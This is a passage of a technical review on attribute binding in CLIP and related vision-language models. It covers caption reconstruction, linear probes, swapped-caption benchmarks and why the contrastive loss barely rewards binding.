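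Nested descriptions are harder still. Lo analyzes codes that bind parts to roles by multiplication, add them up, scale the sum to length one, and repeat this at each level. With $b$ parts per level and $D$ levels, the advantage over a swap is

$$m(D)=2\,b^{-D}.$$

With two parts per level, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. In simulations with 512 dimensions, Lo required an advantage of at least 0.44 to stand out from chance similarities, which allowed only two levels. A lower threshold allows about four. The formula is exact when the bound vectors are perpendicular, but the version for finite dimensions relies on one unproved estimate. The formula applies to this family of codes, and an encoder that represents nested phrases differently could avoid this limit. The limit doesn't affect the two-object scenes on which CLIP fails, because they need only one level.

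## Reconstructing captions from the text embedding: is the text encoder the bottleneck?

CLIP's text encoder gives a caption and its swapped version slightly different vectors, but the distance between them doesn't measure how much of the caption can be recovered from its vector. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a caption from its embedding alone. They argue that if a powerful decoder can't recover a detail, such as which animal is orange, CLIP probably can't use that detail to match images either. The test needs no images, so it can include scenes that nobody has photographed.

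### Rebuilding 18,100 captions

The decoder was T5-large, a pretrained language model. Kamath and colleagues froze each text encoder and trained the decoder to reproduce captions from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million cleaned-up image descriptions from the web.

They then tested it on CompPrompts, a set of 18,100 short captions built from one or two nouns and up to two attributes. They paired the nouns at random, producing captions such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so knowing what usually happens in the world helps little. A reconstruction counts only if it matches the caption exactly. Scores based on word overlap are too generous, because they would give substantial credit for confusing "a penguin on top of a hill" with "a reporter on top of a penguin".

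The last column shows how often reconstructions with the right words had them in the wrong order, for captions where attributes have to go with the right object.

| Text encoder | Numbers per vector | Exact match | Right words, wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 512 | 13.2% | 52% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 768 | 28.5% | 56% |
| NegCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 512 | 28.6% | 37% |
| RoBERTa-CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 512 | 28.9% | 63% |
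| Sentence-BERT | 768 | 41.6% | 44% |
| T5 trained for reconstruction | 1,024 | 92.9% | – |

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with reordered captions as hard negatives. RoBERTa-CLIP's text encoder started from a pretrained language model, and Sentence-BERT was trained only on text. The exact-match averages leave out captions with numbers or negation, on which CLIP did even worse. Both OpenAI encoders scored zero on captions like "two cats and four dogs".

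The last row shows that a single vector can store nearly everything in these captions. That vector is twice as long as ViT-B/32's, but length is not the main obstacle, because NegCLIP doubles ViT-B/32's score with a vector of the same length (512 dimensions). The comparison is still somewhat unfair to CLIP, because Kamath and colleagues trained the T5 encoder specifically to store captions in a form that a T5 decoder can read, and CLIP's training does not reward that.

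### Right words in the wrong places

The CLIP-type encoders averaged 15.8% on captions where word order matters and 34% on captions where it matters less, such as "a cat and a dog". Typical errors swap roles or attach a word to the wrong noun. The decoder turned Sentence-BERT's embedding of "a dentist after examining an ape" into "an ape after examining a dentist". Even with the encoder trained for reconstruction, a "robot dog" in one long caption became a "dog robot".

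The captions where order matters also tend to be longer, so the gap between 34% and 15.8% is not purely an effect of order. The scores for individual caption types make this clearer.

| Caption type | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | NegCLIP | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 42.2% | 91.8% |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
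| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8% | 23.6% | 35.6% | 32.8% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% |
| a cat yawning and a dog stretching | 1.8% | 4.8% | 8.8% | 10.8% |

With ViT-B/32, the decoder did better on captions with two colored animals than on captions with two plain animals, although only the colored ones require binding. NegCLIP's training on reordered captions raised the average by 16 points where word order matters, but also by 13 points where it doesn't.

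The wrong-order rates in the first table are better evidence about binding, since a missing or extra word doesn't count as an error. A random guess would be wrong half the time for captions with two possible word arrangements, and more often for captions with more. The rates for OpenAI's encoders are close to half, so the decoder apparently got little information about binding from their embeddings. NegCLIP's lower rate of 37% suggests that training on swaps makes binding easier to decode.

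### Image pairs whose captions differ by one word

To find out whether details that can't be reconstructed from the text embedding also cause matching errors, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of COCO photographs and wrote a caption for each. The two captions in a pair differ by one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". They call this set ControlledImCaps and score it like Winoground, so chance is 25% for both the text score and the image score. The reconstruction columns below show results on similar captions from CompPrompts.

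| What differs | ViT-L/14: reconstruction | Image score | Text score | RoBERTa-CLIP: reconstruction | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left or right | 29% | 4% | 15% | 92% | 1% | 10% |
| Left or right of something | 4% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 2% | 20% |
| Before or after | 27% | 7% | 30% | 19% | 2% | 23% |
| Verb, one object | 72% | 84% | 89% | 30% | 75% | 91% |
| Verb, two objects | 37% | 46% | 63% | 49% | 50% | 65% |
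| Adjective | 82% | 65% | 85% | 17% | 80% | 87% |

Kamath and colleagues also decoded the ControlledImCaps captions from their embeddings and judged the results by hand, ignoring minor errors. When the decoder got at least one of a pair's two captions wrong, ViT-L/14 failed the image score 96% of the time and the text score 83% of the time. When the decoder got both right, the model still failed the image score 59% of the time and the text score 47% of the time. They conclude that recovering a caption is necessary but not sufficient for matching it to its image.

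There is good evidence that preserving a caption's content in the text embedding is not sufficient for matching the caption to the right image. The decoder could rebuild 92% of captions like "a cat on the left" from RoBERTa-CLIP's embeddings, yet the model almost never matched such captions to their images correctly. The failure must therefore come from the image encoder or from how the image and text embeddings are aligned.

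The claim that reconstruction is necessary is harder to defend. The decoder rebuilt only 17% of RoBERTa-CLIP's single-adjective captions, but the model got a text score of 87% on adjectives, so it doesn't need exact reconstruction to score well. The hand-judged comparison is fairer, though it still mixes easy and hard types of caption. If web captions rarely use "left" or "before" in a way that helps identify the image, both encoders could be bad at these words without one causing the other's errors.

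This set is also weak evidence about binding, because "left" and "right" are different words and even a bag of words could tell the captions apart. The 600 pairs mostly test whether CLIP connects a particular word to what is visible in the image.

### What a failed reconstruction proves

The strangest result is that the decoder for ViT-B/32 reconstructed only 3% of single nouns exactly. CLIP certainly encodes the noun, since the decoder did far better when an adjective came with it. The decoder often failed by adding details, for example turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", which exact match counts as an error. It had presumably learned to expect more than a bare noun because web captions rarely consist of one.

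Training on web captions may also have done little to teach the decoder to extract binding from the embedding. Once the decoder has recovered "horse", "eating" and "grass", it can usually order them using learned patterns of English, so using a faint order signal in the embedding would hardly reduce its training loss. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that T5's language prior can affect the output, and that other kinds of probe might recover more information. Linear probes do recover binding from CLIP's text embeddings.

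Someone who has the encoder can also embed candidate captions and check which vector matches the target, so even a tiny difference between embeddings is enough to tell captions apart. Vec2Text, a decoding method, builds on this idea. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), one network proposes a text, the encoder embeds it, and a second network revises the text using the difference between the new embedding and the target. The process then repeats.

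In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), this method exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 word pieces long. With only one correction step, it exactly recovered 0%, or 1% when *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments, even though the word pieces were about 80% right. These experiments used general text embeddings rather than CLIP's, but they show that a quick decoder can miss much of what a vector contains. Kamath and colleagues' decoder had no correction loop.

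*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for text whose CLIP embedding matches a given one, starting from random word pieces and improving them by gradient steps. For 100 COCO captions and ViT-L/14, the search recovered 34% of the words, but its BLEU score, which is sensitive to word order, was only 8.3 out of 100. The paper suggests that CLIP's bag-of-words behavior could be the reason. But the search only reached an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the target. In Lo's measurements on ViT-B/32, a caption and its swap had a similarity of about 0.97, so the search probably ended too far from the target for word order to make a difference.

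### Sensitivity to small edits

A text encoder can be sensitive to wording without encoding which object has which attribute. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) slightly altered 190 video-search queries and measured how the ranking of about a million video frames changed. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking a lot, and shuffling the remaining words changed it less. They interpret this as bag-of-words behavior, but they shuffled only the reduced queries, not full sentences, and a list of keywords means much the same in any order.

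Adding a period or changing capitalization also affected the results, by more than the small shift in the embedding would suggest. This variation could hide a small difference due to binding.

### Replacing the text encoder with a language model

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) argues that a text encoder can satisfy CLIP's alignment objective without distinguishing captions from versions with swapped words. If so, one remedy is to use an encoder that learned language outside CLIP training. This also tests whether CLIP's text encoder is the main bottleneck, because image-caption matching should improve if it is.

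*LLM2CLIP* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Llama was first trained to give two captions of the same image similar embeddings. It was then frozen and given a small adaptor, and CLIP's image encoder was fine-tuned to match. On average over five datasets, CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 85% of captions, up from 61%. Without the first step, Llama made CLIP worse. These gains don't show that binding improved, because they were largest for long captions, which contain many concepts to match. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) also uses a frozen Llama, with one billion parameters, in industrial-scale training.

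In *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did test swapped captions. They trained an image encoder from scratch to match the embeddings of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained an ordinary CLIP on the same data for comparison. The table shows SugarCrepe accuracy.

| Training captions | Text encoder | Replaced object | Added attribute | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
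|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from the web | CLIP's own | 91.7% | 73.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| Short, from the web | Language model | 93.2% | 86.1% | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Long, synthetic | CLIP's own | 88.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% | 76.3% |
| Long, synthetic | Language model | 92.3% | 92.2% | 66.5% | 72.8% |

With short captions, the language model raised scores on swapped captions by only about 5 to 7 points. Longer captions helped much more with swapped attributes, raising ordinary CLIP's score by 19 points even though it was trained on fewer than half as many examples. With long captions, CLIP's own text encoder beat the language model on this test, so it can evidently learn to handle attributes better when the captions describe them in detail.

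The choice of language model also affects Winoground scores. *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (2024) connected a frozen language model to a frozen DINOv2 image encoder through a small set of trained layers. Switching to a stronger language model, with the same images and image encoder, raised the group score from 8.75% to 15%, which is still below the 16.7% expected by chance.

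Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) report much higher scores in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*: 89% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects and 94% on its swapped attributes. Their model uses a version of Google's Gemini as its text encoder, but they also had Gemini rewrite the captions of a billion images and fine-tuned the model on hard negatives. Without the hard negatives, it scored 65% on ARO's relation test and 82% on attribution. Gemini scored 71% and 82% on the same tests without seeing the images. So the ARO scores are not clear evidence that the better text encoder and captions alone produced binding.

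Fine-tuning only the text encoder can still help. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) did this and reports an average gain of 9% on the image-to-text part of SugarCrepe++, a successor to SugarCrepe. The image embeddings didn't change, so they must already have contained information that the old caption embeddings didn't match.

However, a better text encoder wasn't enough to distinguish left from right. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) combined CLIP's frozen image encoder with a Llama-based text encoder and trained small layers on top. The model had to match captions to photographs of one object to the left or right of another. It chose the correct caption 50% of the time, which is chance. LLaVA, which uses the patch vectors from the same image encoder, was correct 97% of the time.

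When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on only the image encoder's single summary vector, its accuracy fell to 44%. This suggests that the image side is a second bottleneck, at least for spatial relations. But as with Kamath and colleagues' decoder, the model may have failed to read information that the vector does contain.

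## Linear probes: binding within each modality, lost between them

Kamath and colleagues' decoder had to write out a whole caption. Koishigarina and colleagues ran an easier test, using linear probes to check whether an embedding reveals a single fact about a scene, such as the color of the cube. They tested CLIP's image and caption embeddings separately.

A linear probe is a natural choice here because CLIP's own matching is nearly one. For a fixed caption embedding $u$, the score $v\cdot u$ is linear in the image embedding $v$, so the caption acts as a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder. Training the weights instead shows whether any weights would have worked.

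### Reading the color of the cube

Each object has one probe for images and another for captions, and the encoders stay frozen. A cube probe takes the embedding $v$ of a two-object scene that includes a cube, computes $w_a\cdot v+b_a$ for each color $a$, and picks the color with the highest value. The table compares the probes' accuracies on new scenes for CLIP (ViT-L/14) with CLIP's earlier scores at choosing between a caption and its swap.

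| Scenes | Image probe | Caption probe | Chance for a probe | Matching (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 12.5% | 56% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 25% | 51% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 12.5% | 50% |

Two smaller versions of CLIP reached 90% to 98% on images and 98% to 99% on captions.

The test scenes are new in the sense that their two objects never occurred together in training. For example, training may include a brown cube with a blue sphere, and the test a brown cube with a red cylinder. The cube probe is therefore already trained on brown cubes, without which it would have no examples from which to learn the weights for "brown". The scores show that the binding signal carries over to new scenes, but not whether it carries over to new pairs of color and shape.

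PUG:SPARE provides the best evidence of the three datasets because it lacks PUG:SPAR's position shortcut and has 3,696 combinations. CLEVR has only 192, so the test for one shape covers about a dozen combinations.

The probes also scored 99% to 100% on their training scenes, but this means little because a CLEVR cube probe has 768 weights per color and only about a hundred combinations to learn, so it could fit almost any assignment of colors to captions. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses control tasks, whose labels only the probe itself can learn, to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe. Testing on held-out combinations serves a similar purpose here, because memorizing the training scenes doesn't reveal the cube's color in a new one.

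### What a bag of words would score

The 12.5% chance level is the wrong comparison for binding. A perfect bag of words identifies both colors in the scene, so it has to guess only between those two. In CLEVR the two objects also have the same color one time in eight, and then no guess is needed. The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac18+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12\approx 56\%.$$

The probe's accuracy might be slightly lower on held-out scenes, because a strict bag-of-words model gives a scene and its swapped version the same embedding. If the swapped version was in the training set, the probe was trained to give the opposite answer for that embedding.

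Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to behave like bags of words. They started with CLIP's architecture and random weights, then trained the encoders to predict which colors a scene contains but not which object has each color. Probes on these encoders got the object's color right 66% of the time for images and 85% for captions. Both are above the 56% limit for a strict bag of words, so the controls are not strict bags of words.

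To compare the scores, suppose a probe identifies the pairing correctly in a share $p$ of scenes and guesses between the colors present in the rest. Its accuracy is then $p+(1-p)\times 0.5625$, which one can solve for $p$.

| Embeddings (CLEVR) | Probe accuracy | Implied share $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect bag of words | 56% | 0% |
| Control, images | 66% | 22% |
| Control, captions | 85% | 66% |
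| CLIP, images | 96% | 91% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 100% |

The controls probably retain some binding because their training neither rewards nor penalizes it. The removal experiment by Uselis and colleagues showed that even untrained encoders contain some. A caption encoder receives "red" right next to "cube", and it is unlikely to lose that information completely unless training penalizes keeping it.

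The image control is also weak because it was trained only on colors, so it never had to distinguish a cube from a sphere. An encoder that can't tell the shapes apart can't encode which color belongs to the cube. A fairer control, trained on both colors and shapes but not their pairing, might score higher than 66%, which would reduce CLIP's advantage on images. For captions, CLIP's advantage over the control is already modest. CLIP's embeddings clearly contain binding information, but a good part of it may come from the architecture rather than from CLIP's training.

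### Crowded scenes

The caption probes stayed above 80% in CLEVR scenes of up to ten objects, while the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with more.

This drop exaggerates the loss of information, because the question also gets harder. A scene with ten objects and three shapes has more than three cubes on average, and the probe's answer counts as correct only if it gets all their colors right. If there are three cubes of different colors, a random guess of three colors out of eight has a 1 in 56 chance of being right. An accuracy of 60% on such a question may reflect more binding information than 90% with two objects.

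Koishigarina and colleagues took the cluttered scenes for their search task from research on multimodal language models. Each image shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contain one red sphere. Linear classifiers trained on 800 images detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. They did about as well on a version of the task with colored letters. Matching the images to captions with and without "a red sphere" did no better than guessing, and neither did a classifier on an untrained encoder.

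They argue that a bag of words couldn't do this, because red, green, cubes and spheres are in the image anyway. That is true of a list of the concepts present, but a sum also counts them. With $m$ green spheres and $n$ red cubes, a sum of concepts contains "red" $n$ times and "cube" $n$ times. A red sphere adds one more "red" but no "cube":

$$\text{(number of red)}-\text{(number of cubes)}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{without the red sphere}\\ 1 & \text{with it.}\end{cases}$$

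A linear classifier can compute this difference, so it could solve the task from a plain sum without any binding. CLIP may not count precisely enough for this to work with 35 objects, but the experiment can't rule it out. Replacing a green sphere and a red cube with a red sphere and a green cube, instead of adding a red sphere, would rule it out, because each color and shape would occur as often as before and only the pairing would change. The two-object probes already have this property, since a scene and its swap contain the same concepts equally often. They are therefore better evidence of binding than the search task, despite their simpler scenes.

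### Two encoders, two axes

If both embeddings contain the pairing, the two encoders may store it along different directions, which would explain why matching fails. Adding a shared coordinate to the earlier mismatch example shows how this would affect the probes and the scores. Let scene A be a red cube and a blue sphere, and let scene B be a blue cube and a red sphere. The first coordinate represents everything the two scenes have in common. The image encoder stores the interaction terms in the second coordinate, and the text encoder stores them in the third.

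| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.2, 0) | (1, −0.2, 0) |
| Caption | (1, 0, 0.2) | (1, 0, −0.2) |

A linear probe with weights (0, 1, 0) on the images always identifies the right scene, as does one with weights (0, 0, 1) on the captions. But every image has a dot product of 1 with every caption, so all four cosine similarities are 1/1.04, or 0.96. The images' interaction parts are perpendicular to the captions' and contribute nothing to these scores, so the scores cannot distinguish the captions even though the probes can. A linear map that sent the captions' third axis to the second would fix the problem without changing either encoder.

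Matching can fail even if the axes aren't exactly perpendicular. Suppose the captions' interaction part has a cosine of 0.2 with the images' part, so that caption A becomes (1, 0.04, 0.196) and caption B becomes (1, −0.04, −0.196). The right caption now scores 0.969 and the wrong one 0.954. If caption B gets an extra 0.02 with every image, perhaps because its wording is more common, it scores higher for both images. The model is then right half the time, which is no better than chance.

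### How similar the probes are

In the first version of the example, the weights of the image probe and the caption probe have a cosine similarity of zero. To measure this similarity in CLIP, Koishigarina and colleagues joined the weights of all the image probes into one vector, did the same for the caption probes, and compared the two vectors. The cosine similarity was 0.20 for CLEVR, 0.18 for PUG:SPAR and 0.09 for PUG:SPARE. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 after they fitted a linear map to the caption embeddings so that correct captions matched their images.

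The original values are low but not zero. For comparison, two random vectors as long as the joined CLEVR vectors, which have 18,432 entries, would typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Part of the overlap may be unrelated to binding. The cube is more likely to be red if something in the scene is red, so both cube probes should give some weight to redness in general, which CLIP aligns quite well between images and captions.

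The cosine can also understate the alignment. A probe's weights depend on everything else that varies in the embeddings, such as lighting in images, because the probe learns to avoid noisy directions. Two probes can therefore have different weights even if they detect the same signal. A more direct measure would be the cosine between the image difference $v-v'$ and the caption difference $u-u'$ for a scene and its swap. Matching fails, which already suggests that this cosine is small or inconsistent in sign.

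### Why the interaction terms might not line up

Uselis and colleagues' finding that scene embeddings are roughly sums of object vectors explains why the probes work, since the vector for a red cube includes an interaction term specific to red cubes. They then tested whether these terms follow a rule. They trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colors and shapes, and tested it on scenes made only of objects absent from its training data. They scored the predictions with probes trained on the real embeddings. The table shows the best results over all network sizes and amounts of training data.

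| Embeddings | All concepts identified | All objects identified |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |

The network could predict which concepts could be read from a new scene's embedding, but it mostly failed to predict which concepts belonged together. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. A formula that multiplies concept vectors, much like the product vectors of Hersche and colleagues, also recovered almost no objects.

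So CLIP's interaction terms seem to differ from pair to pair in ways that are hard to predict. If the term for a red cube is little help in predicting the term for a red sphere, the image and text encoders can't be aligned by a common rule. They would have to be aligned on each pair separately, and Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why matching fails.

The evidence for this is indirect. CLEVR has only 24 different objects, so the network had few examples to learn a rule from, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that "complexity" is relative to the methods they tried. DINOv2 has the same problem even though it never trained on captions, so contrastive training on image-caption pairs can't be the only cause.

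### Overlapping features in neurons

The workshop study *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) offers another explanation, attributing the fault to superposition in the image encoder. Superposition here means that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features.

They ran CLIP (ViT-L/14) on 500 simple images, each with one to five objects of various shapes, colors and positions, and recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features appeared in them. A neuron's affinity for a feature is that feature's share of these counts. Some neurons had a clearly higher affinity for a few features. One in the sixteenth layer, for example, responded to circles, squares and the color pink.

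Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then used the 1,000 most selective neurons to compute an overlap score for every pair of features. Pairs with higher scores had closer average embeddings, and a nearest-average classifier confused them more often. They call the correlation weak and say that more work is needed to establish a causal link.

The overlap score itself has a more basic problem. For features $f$ and $g$ it is

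$$S(f,g)=\sum_i\left(a_f^{(i)}+a_g^{(i)}\right)=\sum_i a_f^{(i)}+\sum_i a_g^{(i)},$$

where $a_f^{(i)}$ is the affinity of neuron $i$ for $f$, and each neuron's affinities add up to one. Take two neurons, one that responds only to red and one only to squares. Their score for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. Two neurons that each respond half to red and half to squares also score 2. The first pair has no overlap and the second has as much as possible, so the score measures how strongly the neurons represent the two features in total and not whether they share neurons.

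The study also includes heatmaps of the image regions that most affect CLIP's score for a prompt. For "a green square", the map highlighted both a red square and a green circle. This illustrates bag-of-words behavior, but the map is based on the similarity between image and text, so it can't show whether the fault is in the image encoder or in poor alignment. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes reached 95% to 99% accuracy on the same image encoder, so any overlap among its neurons doesn't erase the pairing of attributes with objects in simple scenes. A linear probe can separate features even if every neuron responds to several of them, because it weights and combines many neurons.

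### Why the caption decoder failed

The caption probes almost never got a color wrong. But when Kamath and colleagues' decoder recovered the right words from CLIP's caption embeddings, it put them in the wrong order about half the time. Both results can be correct because the two tests differ in at least three ways.

For a given cube, the probe only has to choose among eight colors, while the decoder has to produce every word of the caption from the whole English vocabulary. The wrong-order rate partly corrects for this difference.

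Training also matters. A probe is trained on the same colors and shapes in many pairings, and its loss, unlike that of a decoder trained on web captions, depends directly on getting the pairing right.

The third difference may be the most important. If CLIP's interaction terms follow no simple rule, a cube probe can learn the terms for cubes from examples, but what it learns is useless for a dentist or a rhino. Kamath and colleagues paired nouns at random, so their decoder was tested on combinations that were probably absent from its training data. It needed a general rule for reading who does what, and Uselis and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP doesn't provide one. On this account, the embeddings contain the binding information, but a probe can read it only after training on examples of the particular objects.

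Nobody seems to have tested this directly. One could train linear probes on Kamath and colleagues' captions, or train their decoder on colored shapes with every color swap included. If the decoder then succeeded on pairs of color and shape it had seen in training but failed on new ones, that would support the explanation.

Results with other kinds of probe are consistent with this. Diwan and colleagues used probes to distinguish the meanings of the two captions in each Winoground item, with several rewordings of each caption. For CLIP, only nonlinear probes worked, and only partly, while linear probes were enough for two models that process images and text together. Winoground captions are much more varied than "red cube and blue sphere".

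Huang and colleagues compared probes on DINOv2's summary vector for scenes with eight colors and eight shapes. Linear probes did worst, while quadratic probes, which can multiply one feature of the embedding by another, nearly matched a much larger deep network. One version scored "red square" as

$$x^\top U_{\text{red}}^\top V_{\text{square}}\,x+b,$$

where $x$ is the summary vector and the matrix $U_{\text{red}}$ is the same for every red object. A probe of this form can reuse what it learns about red squares for red circles. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that binding is missing. For CLIP's matching, however, information that only a quadratic probe can read is of no use, because the score is linear in each embedding.

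### Available but not necessarily used

A common objection to probing is that it shows what information is available in a model, not what the model uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from the simplest model's vectors 82% of the time (chance was 50%), the same as when the training data included both tenses.

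Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When training started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%. But even in an artificial task with the letter "c" inserted into a random half of the strings, the models encoded its presence well above chance. Larger models kept more of this irrelevant information than smaller ones.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that CLIP's matching fails through misalignment. That claim requires the binding information to be available but unused, and the probes and matching tests together show this for simple scenes. The objection is stronger against the idea that CLIP learned to bind because training rewarded it, since a probe could still read some pairings from the bag-of-words controls, which had no reward for binding either. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that a negative probing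 result can be more informative than a positive one.

Other systems built on CLIP may not use the information either. Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder, did poorly on the search task in earlier work.

One could test whether CLIP uses any binding information by removing the interaction terms from its embeddings and checking whether matching gets worse. On simple scenes it could hardly get worse, since CLIP is already near chance at choosing between a caption and its swap. Photographs would be more informative, because CLIP's 64% on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes leaves room for a drop. But estimating the interaction terms would require many photographs of the same objects with their attributes exchanged, and such collections hardly exist outside computer-generated scenes.

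## Training from scratch: does the contrastive objective reward binding?

Probes can read from CLIP's embeddings which color belongs to which object, but CLIP's image-caption matching scores barely reflect it. Training acts directly on those scores, so it apparently did little to align the two encoders on binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to the training task. CLIP is trained on retrieval, where it must pick the right caption out of a batch, and a model can do this well just by recognizing which concepts are present.

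### Retrieval without word order

They tested this by scrambling the captions or images of standard retrieval datasets. On COCO, a model has to find the matching caption for each of 5,000 images, or the matching image for each caption. Random guessing would find the right image 0.02% of the time. The table shows how often the top result was correct.

| Change | CLIP: finding the caption | CLIP: finding the image | BLIP: finding the caption |
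|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 81% |
| Shuffled nouns and adjectives | 42% | 24% | 71% |
| Shuffled all other words | 42% | 25% | 77% |
| Shuffled all words | 34% | 21% | 69% |
| Image cut into nine shuffled patches | 28% | 21% | 59% |

CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers when all words were shuffled, which is more than the "marginal" loss Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe. But its accuracy after shuffling, 34%, is still far above chance, so concepts alone are enough for many correct answers.

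The two middle rows are more informative about binding. Shuffling nouns and adjectives turns "a blue ball behind a green chair" into something like "a green ball behind a blue chair", so attributes end up on the wrong objects. Shuffling the other words leaves "blue ball" and "green chair" intact. CLIP did equally badly in both cases, so its poor performance probably comes from the odd wording, with the broken pairings adding little or nothing. BLIP did worse when the pairings were broken.

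Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about the objective than these tests, which change the data for a model that is already trained. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on ordinary COCO captions with the usual contrastive loss. Its retrieval improved from 50% to 59% for captions and from 30% to 42% for images, but its accuracy at telling a COCO caption from scrambled versions fell from 46% to 36%. Accuracy on swapped attributes rose slightly, from 62% to 65%. So the loss can reward better retrieval even as the model becomes less sensitive to word order.

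Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *A Fistful of Words*, had already removed word order from most of the training data. In a set of 2.9 million image-caption pairs, they dropped the most common words from 90% of the captions and reduced each of these captions to at most four words in random order. A model trained on this set classified 30.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 29.5% for one trained on the intact captions. Both encoders started from pretrained networks and a tenth of the captions stayed intact, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing word order. It also measures only object recognition, which should depend little on word order. Still, CLIP became known for object recognition, and training on full sentences didn't improve it here.

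### What binding is worth to the loss

None of this means that the contrastive objective is indifferent to binding. With unlimited data and complete freedom to choose the scores, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c,$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of image $x$ and caption $y$ occurring as a pair, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose people who see a red cube and a blue sphere write the correct caption 1,000 times as often as the swapped one, and both captions are equally common overall. The correct caption should then score higher by log 1,000, or 6.9 in units of the temperature. A bag of words gives both captions the same score. A perfect minimizer of the loss would therefore bind, as Lo also points out.

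A model that recognizes every concept perfectly but can't bind has no extra loss if no other caption in the batch has the same words, because it can still find the right one. If the batch contains the exact swap, the model has to split the probability evenly between the two captions, which adds log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), to its loss. The same happens when it chooses an image for the caption.

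The average gain from binding is then about

$$(N-1)\,q\,\log 2,$$

where $N$ is the batch size and $q$ is the probability that a random other caption is the exact swap. If $q$ is one in 100 million and the batch has 32,768 pairs, a caption meets its swap about once in 3,000 batches, and the average gain is 0.0002 nats. Random guessing in such a batch costs log 32,768, or 10.4 nats, so binding accounts for about 0.002% of what there is to gain.

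The value of $q$ here is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Probability of a swap, per caption | Gain with a batch of 1,024 | Gain with a batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000007 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000007 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

In the last row, a large batch would contain about three copies of the swap, so the penalty exceeds log 2. Larger batches increase the gain, but going from 1,024 to 32,768 pairs only compensates for swaps being 32 times rarer.

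When a caption and its swap appear in the same batch, the model gives the wrong caption half the probability, and the resulting correction is large. The average is small because such corrections are rare, and updates that improve the recognition of concepts vastly outnumber them.

Lo proves a general version of this argument for a simpler loss that compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time. Replacing any model's scores by their average over all captions with the same words removes its ability to bind. Lo shows that this raises the loss by at most

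$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberately added swaps, which is zero in ordinary training, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a random caption has the same words as the right one. $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in score between the right caption and any caption with different words, and $R$ is the largest difference in score between captions with the same words. The result holds for any model that scores images against captions, including models that process both together.

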